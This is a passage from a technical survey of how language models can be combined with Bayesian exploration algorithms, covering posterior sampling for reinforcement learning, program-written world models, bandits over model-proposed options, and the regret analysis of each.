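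The theorem holds for any language model, including one that starts with a bias towards poor candidates, but it doesn't show that D shrinks. If D averages 0.05, the bound grows by 0.05 every round. In most experiments, ToSFiT took only one training step per round, based on 16 generated candidates. If the best kind of candidate has a probability of one in a million, a sample of 16 will include it about once every 62,500 rounds. Until it appears, the large bonus in the formula has no direct effect, and the agent has to reach that candidate by learning from similar ones.

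Menet and colleagues found that taking several training steps per round improved results on the protein task. On the password task, larger steps helped early on, but the language model then lost its prior knowledge and stopped improving. The circuit task depended heavily on prior knowledge. Omitting the number of qubits from the prompt made results much worse, and starting from uniformly random text produced no valid code.

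ToSFiT found better candidates than seven alternatives on all three tasks, averaged over 25 runs. One alternative ran ordinary Thompson sampling on a fixed pool of 1,000 candidates from the same language model. It improved quickly but couldn't select candidates outside the pool. Another alternative prompted a language model to carry out Thompson sampling entirely within its prompt. This method did significantly worse than ToSFiT. In a timing test on the protein task, fine-tuning added only 19% to the time per round.

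These results measure the best reward found so far, not regret. That is the right measure for protein design, where a failed attempt wastes only the test itself. It is less informative for the shop, where every poor advertisement loses clicks while the agent is learning.

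## What changes if the language model supplies hypotheses about the world and a planner acts on them?

When a language model supplies hypotheses about how the world works, exact Bayesian updating becomes much harder. None of the language-model systems in this section has a proven regret bound. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent also has to plan ahead, and its hypotheses must describe how actions affect both the state and the rewards. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) is the standard Bayesian algorithm for MDPs, and the proof of its regret bound shows what an agent loses when a language model performs some of the steps.

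### How PSRL works

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analysed PSRL for tasks that repeat in episodes of fixed length. The agent starts with a prior over MDPs and repeats four steps:

1. It draws one MDP at random from its posterior.
2. It computes the best policy for that MDP. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state and time step.
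3. It follows this policy for the whole episode.
4. It updates the posterior with the states and rewards it saw.

RiverSwim, a common test, shows why the agent should keep one sampled hypothesis for a whole episode. The states form a chain, and the agent starts at the left end, where swimming left gives a reward of 0.005. The right end gives a reward of 1, but swimming right is against the current, so each attempt succeeds 35% of the time and pushes the agent back 5% of the time. An agent that sampled a new hypothesis at every step would rarely reach the larger reward.

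For a small chain like this, the update only requires counting outcomes. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Suppose each of three outcomes (advance, stay, fall back) starts with a count of 1/3. After ten attempts with three advances, the estimated chance of advancing is (3 + 1/3)/(10 + 1) ≈ 0.30.

The regret proof relies on the fact that, given the history, the real MDP and the sampled MDP have the same distribution. Suppose an agent can earn 0.03 per episode for certain by staying near the start. It assigns 20% probability to a world where swimming upstream earns 1 and 80% to one where it earns nothing. In the first episode, PSRL has a 20% chance of swimming upstream. If it does, the sampled MDP's predicted reward is 1 but the average reward is 0.2, so the expected overestimate is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which equals the expected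 regret.

Osband and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general. Regret therefore depends on prediction error, which shrinks as data come in. The equality fails for an agent that always acts on the most probable world. In the same example, that agent never swims upstream, so it never gets the data that would correct it. It expects a reward of 0.03 and receives 0.03, so its prediction error is zero, but its expected regret is 0.194 in every episode.

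With S states, A actions, τ steps per episode and T steps in total, the resulting bound on Bayesian regret is of order τS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) improved it to τ√(SAT). For a river with three states, two actions and six steps per episode, the older bound after 100 episodes is 624, which is more than the 600 an agent could lose, and the newer bound is 360. After 10,000 episodes, the newer bound is 3,600 out of a possible 60,000.

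Both bounds apply to regret averaged over worlds drawn from the agent's own prior. Osband and colleagues show that their bound also limits the regret in any single MDP to which the prior gives positive probability. As with bandits, this limit is weak when that probability is small. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) names variants of PSRL that add optimism to get tight worst-case bounds.

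### World models written as programs

Counting works for three states but not for a building with thousands of possible layouts. A short program can cover all of those layouts with a few rules, and language models are good at writing short programs. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes POMDP Coder, a system in which a language model writes such programs.

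A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state. Instead, it gets an observation whose probability depends on the state and the last action. The agent holds a belief, a probability for each possible state. In the classic tiger problem, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure, and listening correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. The belief that the tiger is on the left starts at 50%, then rises to 85% after one growl from the left and 97% after two.

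That calculation takes the 85% as given. An agent in an unfamiliar world is also uncertain about its model of that world, including how reliable listening is. POMDP Coder handles uncertainty about the hidden state with Bayes' rule, approximated by a particle filter. The filter keeps a sample of possible states, moves each one as the model predicts, and favours those that fit the observation. POMDP Coder doesn't treat the model itself this way, but searches for one good program and then acts as if that program were true.

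POMDP Coder starts from ten human demonstrations and a code template that defines the form of states, actions and observations. The language model writes four programs, for the initial state, the transitions, the observations and the rewards. POMDP Coder scores each program by its coverage, the share of recorded outcomes to which the program assigns nonzero probability. To choose which candidate to repair, it models each one's coverage with a Beta distribution and applies Thompson sampling. It then sends the chosen program back to the language model with examples the program failed to cover. After up to 25 repairs, it keeps the candidate with the highest coverage.

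Thompson sampling therefore directs the search for programs, but not the exploration of the world. Because the agent plans with a single program, it has no reason to test whether that program is right, just as the agent that never swam upstream had none. It may still look for the hidden state, since its planner searches over beliefs and assigns value to observations that lead to better decisions.

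Coverage is also a crude substitute for the likelihood. In the tiger problem, a program in which listening gives a random answer has full coverage, because it allows both answers. An agent with that program would have no reason to listen. Comparing likelihoods would reveal the error. If 17 of 20 answers were right, the data would be about 220 times as probable under the accurate program as under the random one. Curtis and colleagues tried measures that compare whole distributions, but found that they caused more overfitting and gave the language model less useful feedback. They acknowledge that coverage favours programs that are too broad.

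POMDP Coder was tested on the tiger problem, a rock-sampling problem and five small grid worlds, which had been modified so that the language model couldn't rely on memorised versions. In all seven, it matched or beat a language model that chose actions directly, a policy copied from the demonstrations, and a model built from tables of counts. The copied policy and the count-based model failed mainly because the grid worlds had far more starting positions than the ten demonstrations could show. The language model that chose actions directly often got stuck in loops.

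The two ablations show how much the system depends on people to explore. A version that learned only from the demonstrations sometimes walked into lava, because no demonstration had shown that lava kills. A version without demonstrations explored at random, and in a task with a locked door it rarely discovered what the key was for.

Curtis and colleagues also ran the system on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot that had to find an apple. A baseline that assumed the apple could be anywhere succeeded in all ten runs in a small room and eight of ten in a large one. POMDP Coder learned from the demonstrations which kind of furniture the apple was always on, and searched more efficiently. Each training example had to include the true state, including what the agent couldn't see at the time. This is easy to provide when only the apple's location is unknown, but much harder in a cluttered house.

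*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its system, Pinductor, runs each candidate program through a particle filter to score how well the program explains the observations. Pinductor performed about as well as methods with access to the hidden states, and competitively with neural-network agents that had 330 times as many episodes. It did worse when the researchers withheld meaningful information about the environment, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from the language model's prior knowledge.

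Pinductor's score is closer to a likelihood than coverage is, but it isn't one. It converts the distance between predicted and actual observations into a probability, using a softness the designer sets. It also averages over the belief after each observation has reweighted it. Suppose one program puts the goal in any of 100 cells with equal probability, and another puts it in the correct cell. When the agent sees the goal, the ordinary likelihood favours the second program by a factor of 100. With enough particles, Pinductor's score barely separates them, because the filter has already discarded the 99 wrong cells.

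### Many small programs instead of one

An error anywhere in a single large program can ruin its predictions. *PoE-World*, by Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, splits the world model into hundreds of small programs, which they call experts. One expert might encode that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left. The probability of the next observation is

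p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^θ₁ · p₂(next)^θ₂ · …

where p_i is the prediction of expert i and θ_i is its weight. If one expert gives a ball a 90% chance of moving left, another gives it 20%, and both weights are 1, the combined chance is 69%. With a weight of zero for the second expert, it returns to 90%. After the language model has written the experts, an ordinary optimiser finds the weights that make the recorded data most probable, and the system deletes experts with low weights.

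This method can combine the accurate parts of several hypotheses because each expert covers only part of the world, whereas Bayes' rule only reweights whole hypotheses. But the fit gives a single value for each weight and no measure of uncertainty, so the agent has no distribution to sample from. Piriyakulkij and colleagues state that they don't address exploration.

The tests used two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and altered versions with rearranged objects. The agent got a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 steps of its own. The baselines were PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without a world model), a language model that chose actions directly, and WorldCoder, which writes one program for the whole game.

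| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model chooses | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

A score of −12.3 in Pong is still a clear defeat. Montezuma's Revenge is the more impressive result, because an agent scores nothing until it has made a long sequence of moves to reach a key, and the demonstration never reached that key. In a separate count, however, the planner succeeded in only five of nine attempts, and in four of nine on the altered version. The altered games are good evidence that the programs describe real rules rather than the details of the demonstration. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt the object-detection software by hand for each game, so the language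 model started from a list of objects rather than pixels.

### A prior over actions

A language model can also help a planner without describing the world at all. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, treat its suggestions as a prior over actions and reweight them by learned values:

q(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a)/α )

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the language model suggests action a in state s. Q(s, a) is a neural network's estimate of the total future reward, and α sets how strongly Q affects the agent's choice. Suppose the model suggests three actions with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their Q values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and α is 0.2. The agent then chooses them with probabilities of 0.11, 0.26 and 0.63.

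The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with exp(Q/α) in place of the likelihood of data. Yan and colleagues derive it by treating "this action leads to success" as if the agent had observed it, with a probability that rises with Q. The formula balances high value against closeness to the language model's suggestions. It doesn't account for uncertainty, so an action the agent has tried once gets the same treatment as one it has tried a thousand times if their estimated values are equal.

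If p(a|s) is zero, so is q(a|s), however valuable the action is. The practical version can also exclude actions with nonzero probability, because the agent asks the language model for k suggestions, usually five, and chooses among only those by value. Yan and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches the formula as k grows without limit. With k = 5, an action that the model suggests 10% of the time is among the candidates in 41% of cases, and one that it suggests 1% of the time is among them in about 5%. The agent also considers only suggested actions when it estimates the value of later states. If the language model never suggests the best action in some state, the agent undervalues every route that leads there.

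In the tests, narrowing the choice of actions helped far more than it hurt. ALFWorld is a text game of household tasks with up to 50 possible actions at a time. On one type of task, the agent scored 0.19 when it took Qwen-1.5 7B's first suggestion. When it used learned values to choose among the model's suggestions, the score rose to 0.62 with five suggestions and 0.77 with ten, then fell to 0.65 with fifteen. Yan and colleagues think a longer list is more likely to include the best action, but also brings in actions whose values the network has never learned.

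The method also needs less data. In a cooking game, it completed the recipe most of the time after learning from about 1,000 recorded steps, with an average reward of 1.01. Without suggestions, the same algorithm stayed at 0.32 with up to 12,000 steps but reached 1.33 with 24,000. The version with suggestions reached 1.19 with 4,000 steps, the largest dataset it was tested on. A limited set of actions may therefore lower an agent's reward once it has enough data, but the version with suggestions wasn't tested on enough data to tell.

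### Language models that carry out PSRL themselves

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, kept PSRL's sequence of steps but used a language model for each one. The "posterior" is a text summary of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty. One language model reads the summary and describes a plausible version of the world. A second chooses actions that would be best in that world. After the episode, a third rewrites the summary based on what happened.

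A text summary can express knowledge that fits no standard distribution, but nothing ensures that the language model updates it by Bayes' rule or samples worlds from it with the right frequencies. Arumugam and Griffiths acknowledge that the summary isn't a true posterior. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) recommends existing algorithms more generally as templates for language agents, though a template that fixes the order of the steps doesn't ensure that each step is correct.

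In the simplest test, a five-armed bandit with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the prior was stated in words as "Beta(1, 1)", and the updating model correctly counted successes and failures. The sampling model was less reliable. At a temperature of 1, in many runs it mostly drew worlds in which the arm with the most successes so far was best, so the agent explored too little. At 1.2, the agent had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling over 100 rounds. As with TS-LLM, the amount of exploration depended on the temperature as well as on the evidence.

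In a three-state RiverSwim with six steps per episode, the PSRL-based agent's regret grew linearly when GPT-4o filled all three roles, because the model couldn't maintain a coherent summary of rewards and transitions. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, regret was sublinear and about as low as classic PSRL's. The same change barely helped Reflexion, an agent that writes advice to itself after each episode, and it worsened the performance of another agent, which learns from past episodes in its prompt. This suggests that the structure of PSRL helped the agent benefit from a better model.

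The comparison with classic PSRL is not quite like for like, since the two agents started from different Dirichlet priors. A regret curve that flattens during an experiment also doesn't show how regret grows in the long run. The agent's planning failed again on a longer river, even with the better model. Random transitions seem to be the main difficulty, because they require the agent to weigh many possible futures.

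Two other tasks had deterministic transitions: a combination lock with 720 possible codes, and Wordle, in which the agent guesses a five-letter word. The agent explored better than the baselines on both. Arumugam and Griffiths describe these tasks as out of reach of classic PSRL because the feedback comes in words. But once someone has translated the feedback into a machine-readable form, a short program can compute the exact posterior for the lock by deleting every code that conflicts with the feedback, so a language model is hardly needed for that update.

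In the last task, which is closer to real use, the agent had 20 turns to solve a customer's technical problem by asking questions or suggesting solutions. GPT-4o supplied a list of possible causes with probabilities, but the list sometimes omitted the true cause, and exact updating can't correct that omission. When the researchers added the true cause to the list and let GPT-4o assign its probability, the agent did far better than the baselines. A shop or help desk couldn't add it because it wouldn't know the answer.

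### Why PSRL's proof does not carry over

The proof assumes that the prior and likelihood are correct and that each sampled world is a random draw from the exact posterior. If there is an error in the sampling or updating, regret no longer equals prediction error, so accurate predictions no longer imply low regret. Small planning errors are less harmful. Arumugam and Griffiths note that classic PSRL still has a Bayesian regret bound when the policy is only approximately optimal for the sampled world.

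| System | Steps for the language model | Update | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRL with counts | None | Exact | Yes, Bayesian |
| POMDP Coder | Writes and repairs programs | Heuristic for the model, approximate for the hidden state | None |
| Pinductor | Writes and repairs programs | Heuristic for the model, approximate for the hidden state | None |
| PoE-World | Writes small programs | Approximate: a single best fit | None |
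| Yan and colleagues | Suggests actions | Heuristic: learned values, no beliefs about the world | None |
| Arumugam and Griffiths | Samples, plans and updates | Heuristic: a rewritten text | None |

Pinductor comes closest to a random draw. At the end of its search, it picks at random among programs whose scores lie within one standard deviation of the best. This avoids relying too much on small differences in score, but its selection probabilities don't follow the posterior. PSRL's theorem also assumes that the agent sees the state, so it wouldn't cover a POMDP even if Pinductor sampled from the posterior.

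A proof for the agent with three language models would need an assumption like RAFA's. The systems that write programs could be repaired explicitly by keeping all the candidate programs, giving each a prior weight, multiplying that weight by a proper likelihood, and drawing one program per episode. This would be PSRL over a list of programs. None of the three systems does this, and the list would still be a problem because the language model writes it after seeing some of the data.

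### Hypotheses written after the data

Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. A language model sees the result and proposes that the coin has an 80% chance of heads. Scored on the same ten tosses, the proposal beats a fair coin by a factor of

0.8⁸ · 0.2² / 0.5¹⁰ = 6.9

This Bayes factor looks like solid evidence against a fair coin, but the language model chose 0.8 because it fits these tosses, so the data count twice. When the coin is fair, the factor averages exactly 1 if the rival hypothesis was fixed before the tosses, but 4.7 if the rival always matches the observed share of heads. The method will therefore tend to produce evidence against a fair coin even when the coin is fair.

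In *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads 150 recent transitions from a text game and proposes rules, for example that water makes seeds grow. A second language model measures how probable the same transitions are under those rules. The system then accepts or rejects the proposal with the Metropolis algorithm, which always accepts rules that score better than the current ones and sometimes accepts rules that score worse.

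The Metropolis algorithm can draw from the correct posterior even when the proposals depend on the data, but only if the acceptance rule corrects for how often the proposer suggests each hypothesis. WorldLLM omits this correction and compares only the scores. If proposals didn't depend on the current hypothesis, the result would be a posterior whose prior is how often the proposer suggests each hypothesis. In the coin example, a model that suggests 0.8 nine times as often as 0.5 after seeing the tosses would raise the factor favoring 0.8 from 6.9 to 62. The current rules are also at a disadvantage, because the system scores them on new transitions, while the model proposes replacements just after reading those transitions.

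WorldLLM's update is therefore heuristic. It has no regret bound either, since its environment has no rewards. Double counting makes the agent too confident in the proposals, but they can still be useful. In the experiments with hard-coded policies for collecting data, the rules improved predictions on a separate test set for every type of transition.

One remedy is to score a new hypothesis only on data that arrive after it. The proposal of 0.8 then starts with whatever weight w the designer gives it, and the first ten tosses do not count in its favour. If the next ten tosses produce six heads, the factor is 0.43, which is evidence for the fair coin. If the coin does have an 80% chance of heads, about ten tosses after the proposal will typically bring the factor back to 6.9. That delay is minor in a long task but severe in a task of ten rounds.

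POMDP Coder applies part of this remedy. It shows the language model only a training portion of the data and includes a test portion in the score. The locked-door task shows why a separate portion is useful, since the program for the initial state covered 88% of the training data but only 24% of the test data. The protection is incomplete because the system still chooses among many candidates partly by their test scores. Pinductor scores its programs on trajectories that the language model has already seen.

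Scoring a new hypothesis on later data restores a guarantee only for the rounds after it is added. If the hypothesis is true and the list stays fixed, an exact Thompson sampler's regret over those rounds is at most its Bayesian regret divided by w, the hypothesis's starting weight. The regret from before the addition remains, and each further addition may restart the bound. If 10,000 rounds are split into 25 equal stretches, a bound of √T on each stretch of T rounds adds up to 500, compared with 100 for a single stretch. The Bayesian bound itself would require w to be the correct probability of the new hypothesis given the old data, which the agent hasn't calculated.

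The other remedy is to reserve prior probability for hypotheses before they are proposed. Before the first toss, the designer might give the fair coin 50% and divide the rest equally among ten other values: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The value 0.8 then has a prior of 5%, whether or not anyone has proposed it. After the ten tosses its posterior is 23%, compared with 34% for the fair coin. With equal priors on just those two values, 0.8 would have had a posterior of 87%. For programs, the designer could halve the prior with each additional bit of length. The language model then affects only how soon the agent finds a good program, not how probable that program is, so the agent can score it on all the data.

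With a prior fixed in this way, Osband and colleagues' bound for a single MDP covers every program that has positive probability and describes an MDP of the kind they study. But the bound requires draws from the full posterior, and the agent can't compute the likelihood of programs that nobody has written. It can compute the correct odds between two programs on its list, but not the probability of the whole list. The bound is also very weak for long programs. A 20-bit program would have a prior of about one in a million, so its regret bound would be about a million times the Bayesian one.

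A designer can reserve probability only for hypotheses that the chosen format can express. In both POMDP Coder and Pinductor, a person defines the types of object and action that a program may mention. *OPINE-World* (2026), built for the interactive games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, instead revises its representation while it explores. If the agent can state a hypothesis only after such a revision, a prior over programs in the original format gives that hypothesis no probability.

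## What does the division of labour cost on open-ended tasks?

On an open-ended task, the division of labour leaves out whatever the designer can't express in the algorithm's terms. A missing option or an unmeasured goal lowers the true reward in every round. The regret bound doesn't include this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best option on the agent's list, as measured by the reward the designer defined.

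### What the algorithm needs before it starts

Suppose the shop asks an agent to improve its checkout software. An explicit updater can't start until somebody has specified a set of actions, a numerical reward, a likelihood and a problem that repeats.

In an open-ended coding task, the possible actions are all the changes anyone could make to the code. If a language model lists ten of them, such as storing the results of a slow database query or removing an unused library, the algorithm can choose only from those ten.

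The designer also has to turn "improve" into a number to reward, such as speed, the share of automated tests that the code passes, or the share of customers who complete a purchase. All of these are easy to measure, but an agent rewarded only for speed might remove the fraud check.

The likelihood is easy to specify for repeated timings of one version, which vary around an average, but harder to specify for changes that interact. Storing the query's results and rewriting the query might each halve the waiting time, but doing both may gain little more than doing one. An algorithm that keeps a separate distribution for each change can't represent this interaction.

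A bandit also assumes that the agent can choose the same arm again and get a new reward from the same distribution. But once the agent has removed the library, removing it again does nothing. The designer can restore the repetition by treating each finished version of the software as an arm and sending each customer to one version. That is the advertising problem again, but the bandit now only chooses between versions that somebody else has to write.

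Simple regret, the gap between the version the shop finally gets and the best one, may be a better measure here than total regret. If the agent tests its versions on a spare computer, a bad version only wastes time, and the shop cares about the final version.

### What a fixed menu costs

Suppose the agent chooses a version for each of T customers, and mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its total loss is

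T · (best conceivable reward − best listed reward) + regret within the list

A good algorithm's regret on K options over T rounds is at most √(KT), ignoring constant factors. The table compares two menus of options for T = 10,000.

| Options | Gap to the best conceivable | Loss from the gap | Regret within the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 316 | 1,316 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 500 | 447 | 947 |

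In a long campaign, the shorter menu has the better regret bound but the larger total loss. The bound covers only regret relative to the best option on the menu. It excludes the loss from better options missing from the menu, which is three times as large for the shorter one. Neither a better bandit algorithm nor more data can reduce that loss. On these figures, the shorter menu is better in campaigns of fewer than about 690 rounds, because the agent doesn't have time to compare twenty options.

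Designers can rarely measure the gap because the best possible reward is usually unknown. Harris and Slivkins built a task in which it is known. GPT-4o read the abstract of a scientific paper and proposed one, two or five titles, and UCB1 then chose among them for 1,000 rounds. A title's mean reward was the similarity between its embedding and that of the paper's real title, so the real title would score 1.

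Over the six fields of physics reported in most detail, the average reward was 0.70 with one title, 0.73 with two and 0.74 with five. With one title there is nothing to learn, so the whole loss of 0.30 per round comes from the menu of titles. With five titles, the total loss fell to 0.26, including the regret from learning. The measure is strict, because a title worded differently from the real one may be just as good. Even so, the language model's options were much better than those of a retrieval method that picked five titles of other papers and averaged about 0.42.

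Longer lists did not always help. In the film task, Mistral-7B's lists of 19 films scored 675, which is 60 less than its lists of ten, while Qwen-2.5's score barely changed. A list with one random film from each of 19 genres scored 617. In a third task, language models proposed up to ten answers to an open-ended question, and lists of three or four usually did best. UCB1 has to try every option, so an extra one is worth including only if it is likely enough to be the best.

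### Prior knowledge or search?

Harris and Slivkins used the language model only to write the list. Many systems also use it to run the search, in a loop where it proposes a candidate, receives the result and proposes another. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether such loops succeed through effective search or through the model's prior knowledge of good answers.

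In the first experiment, a language model had 50 attempts to find the minimum of an unknown function. Prior knowledge could hardly help, because the model saw only the allowed range and its earlier results. It was compared with CMA-ES, a classical method that keeps a normal distribution over promising solutions and updates it by fixed formulas, and with Centaur, which runs CMA-ES but lets a language model replace some of its proposals. Centaur resembles a hybrid agent, although its updates aren't Bayesian. The table shows how many problems each side won, averaged over three language models.

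| Problems | Language model vs CMA-ES | Language model vs Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| 100 functions with many local minima | 82–18 | 81–19 |
| 100 problems based on physical systems | 40–60 | 33–67 |
| 48 standard problems in two dimensions | 26–22 | 23–25 |
| 48 standard problems in five dimensions | 13–35 | 10–38 |

The language models searched greedily. When Redko and colleagues gave them ten random points, their next proposal was always near the best of the ten, even when the prompt told them to act as a Bayesian optimiser. Greedy search works well when good solutions are almost everywhere, as in the first row, but badly when the best solution is isolated, as in the physical problems.

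Centaur did only slightly better against the plain language model than CMA-ES alone did, so the model's proposals apparently added little to CMA-ES on these problems. We would expect this when the model has no relevant knowledge.

The second experiment was closer to the checkout software. The language models wrote kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, and revised them up to five times after seeing error messages and timings. The classical competitor, MetaSchedule, learns to predict which variants of a kernel will be fast and measures the most promising ones. At the benchmark's usual input sizes, the two performed about equally well. At small, unusual sizes, MetaSchedule's kernel was faster in 65–71% of cases, depending on the language model.

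Feedback also helped less in an unfamiliar programming language. On the harder kernels with small inputs, the share of correct kernels from DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 35% to 56% over five rounds in CUDA, a common language, but fell from 77% to 49% in TVM IR, a rare one. An agent that saves its best version would keep its earlier successes, even though its later proposals got worse.

Redko and colleagues conclude that these systems depend more on the model's prior knowledge than on the feedback. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive because, as they acknowledge, the CUDA and TVM IR tasks differed in more than the language. MetaSchedule also ran at its default settings, so it probably measured many more variants than the language models did.

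The models chose nearly the same numerical settings for a kernel, such as how many elements it processes at once, whatever input size the prompt specified. Three values covered up to 78% of the kernels. Kernels with these settings ran up to 1.76 times slower than kernels with the best settings. When the researchers fixed the code and varied only the settings, a classical optimiser searched more widely than the language model and found faster kernels. For the checkout software, the language model could therefore write the code and leave its numerical settings to an explicit algorithm.

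Evidence from reinforcement learning is more limited. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played Atari games from screenshots. In Freeway, where the player only has to cross a road, it scored 21 points without training. Rainbow, a conventional learning agent, scored 8 after 250,000 steps and 32 after 2.5 million. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o identified fetching the key as a goal, but it couldn't time its jumps and scored nothing. Sasso and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

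Sasso and colleagues then built a simple hybrid in which PPO learned as usual and GPT-4o took over at random moments for a fixed number of steps. Over 100,000 steps of Freeway and five runs, the hybrid learned significantly faster than PPO alone, and faster than PPO with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. But they chose Freeway because they knew GPT-4o's strategy was correct there and the controls were simple. They present the result as an upper bound on the benefit and expect much less where the advice is unreliable. Each query to GPT-4o also requires extra computation.

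### Letting the list grow

The designer can let the agent request new options as it runs instead of fixing the full set in advance. The infinite-armed bandit models this setting. In each round, the agent either replays an arm or draws a new one from a reservoir, which is a probability distribution over mean rewards. In a hybrid agent, the language model serves as the reservoir.

The number of draws the agent needs depends on how rare near-best arms are in the reservoir. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) makes the standard assumption that the chance of drawing an arm within x of the best is roughly proportional to x^β. If the chance equals x^β, getting within 0.05 of the best takes on average four or five draws when β is ½, 20 when β is 1, and 8,000 when β is 3. According to *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026), the rarity of near-best arms also determines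 the lowest rate at which regret can grow. A language model that knows the subject well gives the agent a smaller β.

With β = 1, a list of K options leaves a gap of about 1/K, as in the two menus above. For T = 10,000 rounds, T/K + √(KT) is smallest at about 34 options, where the total loss is 877. The lowest achievable loss is smaller, because √(KT) allows for all the options being hard to tell apart, and an agent can drop a clearly poor option after a few trials.

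*Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) studies the version in which only the final choice counts, which suits software that the agent tests before release. If β is 3 and the agent can run 1,000 tests, trying a new option each time would produce a best option within about 0.1 of the highest possible value. But the agent would have to identify that option from a single test of each.

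All these results measure regret relative to the top of the reservoir. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) makes this explicit by defining the agent's goal as finding an arm in the reservoir's top fraction, such as the best 1%. About 300 independent draws include at least one such arm with 95% probability. But if the checkout is slow because of the payment provider, and the language model never proposes changing the provider, even the top 1% of its proposals may be poor. Drawing more proposals reduces the part of the gap that comes from having too few options, but not the part that comes from options the language model never proposes.

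A language model's proposals also aren't independent draws, since it tends to repeat itself. Many systems deliberately make each new proposal depend on earlier ones. REx (Tang et al., 2024) treats every program written so far as a bandit arm. Like POMDP Coder, it uses Thompson sampling to choose which program the language model should refine next. *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB* (2026) reports that REx solved more problems with fewer calls to the language model.

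*PCBSchemaGen* (2026) extends this method to circuit board design. A checking program scores each design between 0 and 1, and each step adds one design to the list. A new design's prior is a Beta distribution centred on its score. Suppose a design scores 0.8 and the designer gives this score the weight of ten trials. The design then starts at Beta(8, 2). If its first refinement scores 0.6, the update adds 0.6 to α and 0.4 to β, which gives Beta(8.6, 2.4) with a mean of 0.78. The refinement then joins the list with a prior mean of 0.6.

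The explicit algorithm is useful for choosing which draft the language model should refine next. But it estimates the average score of a draft's refinements, while the designer wants one refinement that passes every check. A draft that scores 0.8 may never lead to one, while a draft that scores 0.5 may need only a single correction. The infinite-armed theorems don't cover this case, since they assume that new arms come from a fixed reservoir. ToSFiT also changes the reservoir, by retraining the language model to propose better candidates.

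### When the tests miss part of the goal

An agent can learn whether its checkout software passes the tests, but the tests may not capture what the shop wants. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, represent this by splitting the reward into a part that the agent can observe by running code and a part that it can't. They study a language model that writes a program and its tests, reads the test report and tries again. Treating this loop as Thompson sampling, they bound the expected regret over T rounds by

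b·√(T·Γ) + T·Δ

where b depends on the number of possible programs and tests, and Γ measures the agent's total uncertainty about the observable part. Δ is the loss per round that would remain if the agent knew everything that running code could reveal. Like the gap in a menu, it adds to the loss in every round, and further test runs don't reduce it.

To estimate Δ, they compared agents that received the true tests with agents that wrote their own.

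| Tasks | Estimated Δ |
|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard (programs that use many libraries) | 30.7% |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim (quantum programming) | 16.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 5.3% |
| LeetCodeDataset (programming puzzles) | about 0% |

The LeetCode puzzles typically come with examples of correct inputs and outputs, which leave little doubt about the goal. When the researchers added a description of the tests and similar examples to the quantum tasks, the improvement from repeated feedback rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percentage points. A clearer description can therefore help more than further exploration.

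The agent can also estimate ambiguity by comparing its own recent programs. If the description determines what the program should do, these programs should all behave alike. This method gave estimates of 27% for BigCodeBenchHard and 12% for the quantum tasks, somewhat below the values in the table. The agent could ask the user for clarification when the estimate is high. But if the language model made the same wrong assumption every time, the programs would agree and the estimate would be low despite the ambiguity.

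The theorem is hard to apply. It requires the language model's proposals to be Thompson samples, an assumption close to RAFA's. Menet and colleagues argue that training on records of failed attempts followed by solutions teaches a model to produce such samples. The theorem also assumes that the observable and hidden parts of the reward are independent. Suppose a program is either correct (1) or not (0), and its tests either pass (1) or fail (0). The hidden part is correctness minus the test result, so it is 0 or −1 after a pass and 0 or 1 after a failure. If both test results are possible, the two parts can be independent only if the hidden part is always zero.

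The measured Δ reflects poor test-writing as well as ambiguity. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1, made good use of the true tests but hardly improved with tests they had written themselves, even though the task descriptions were the same. An explicit updater wouldn't close this gap, because an exact posterior over the pass rate contains no information about a goal that the tests leave out.

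### What extra model calls buy

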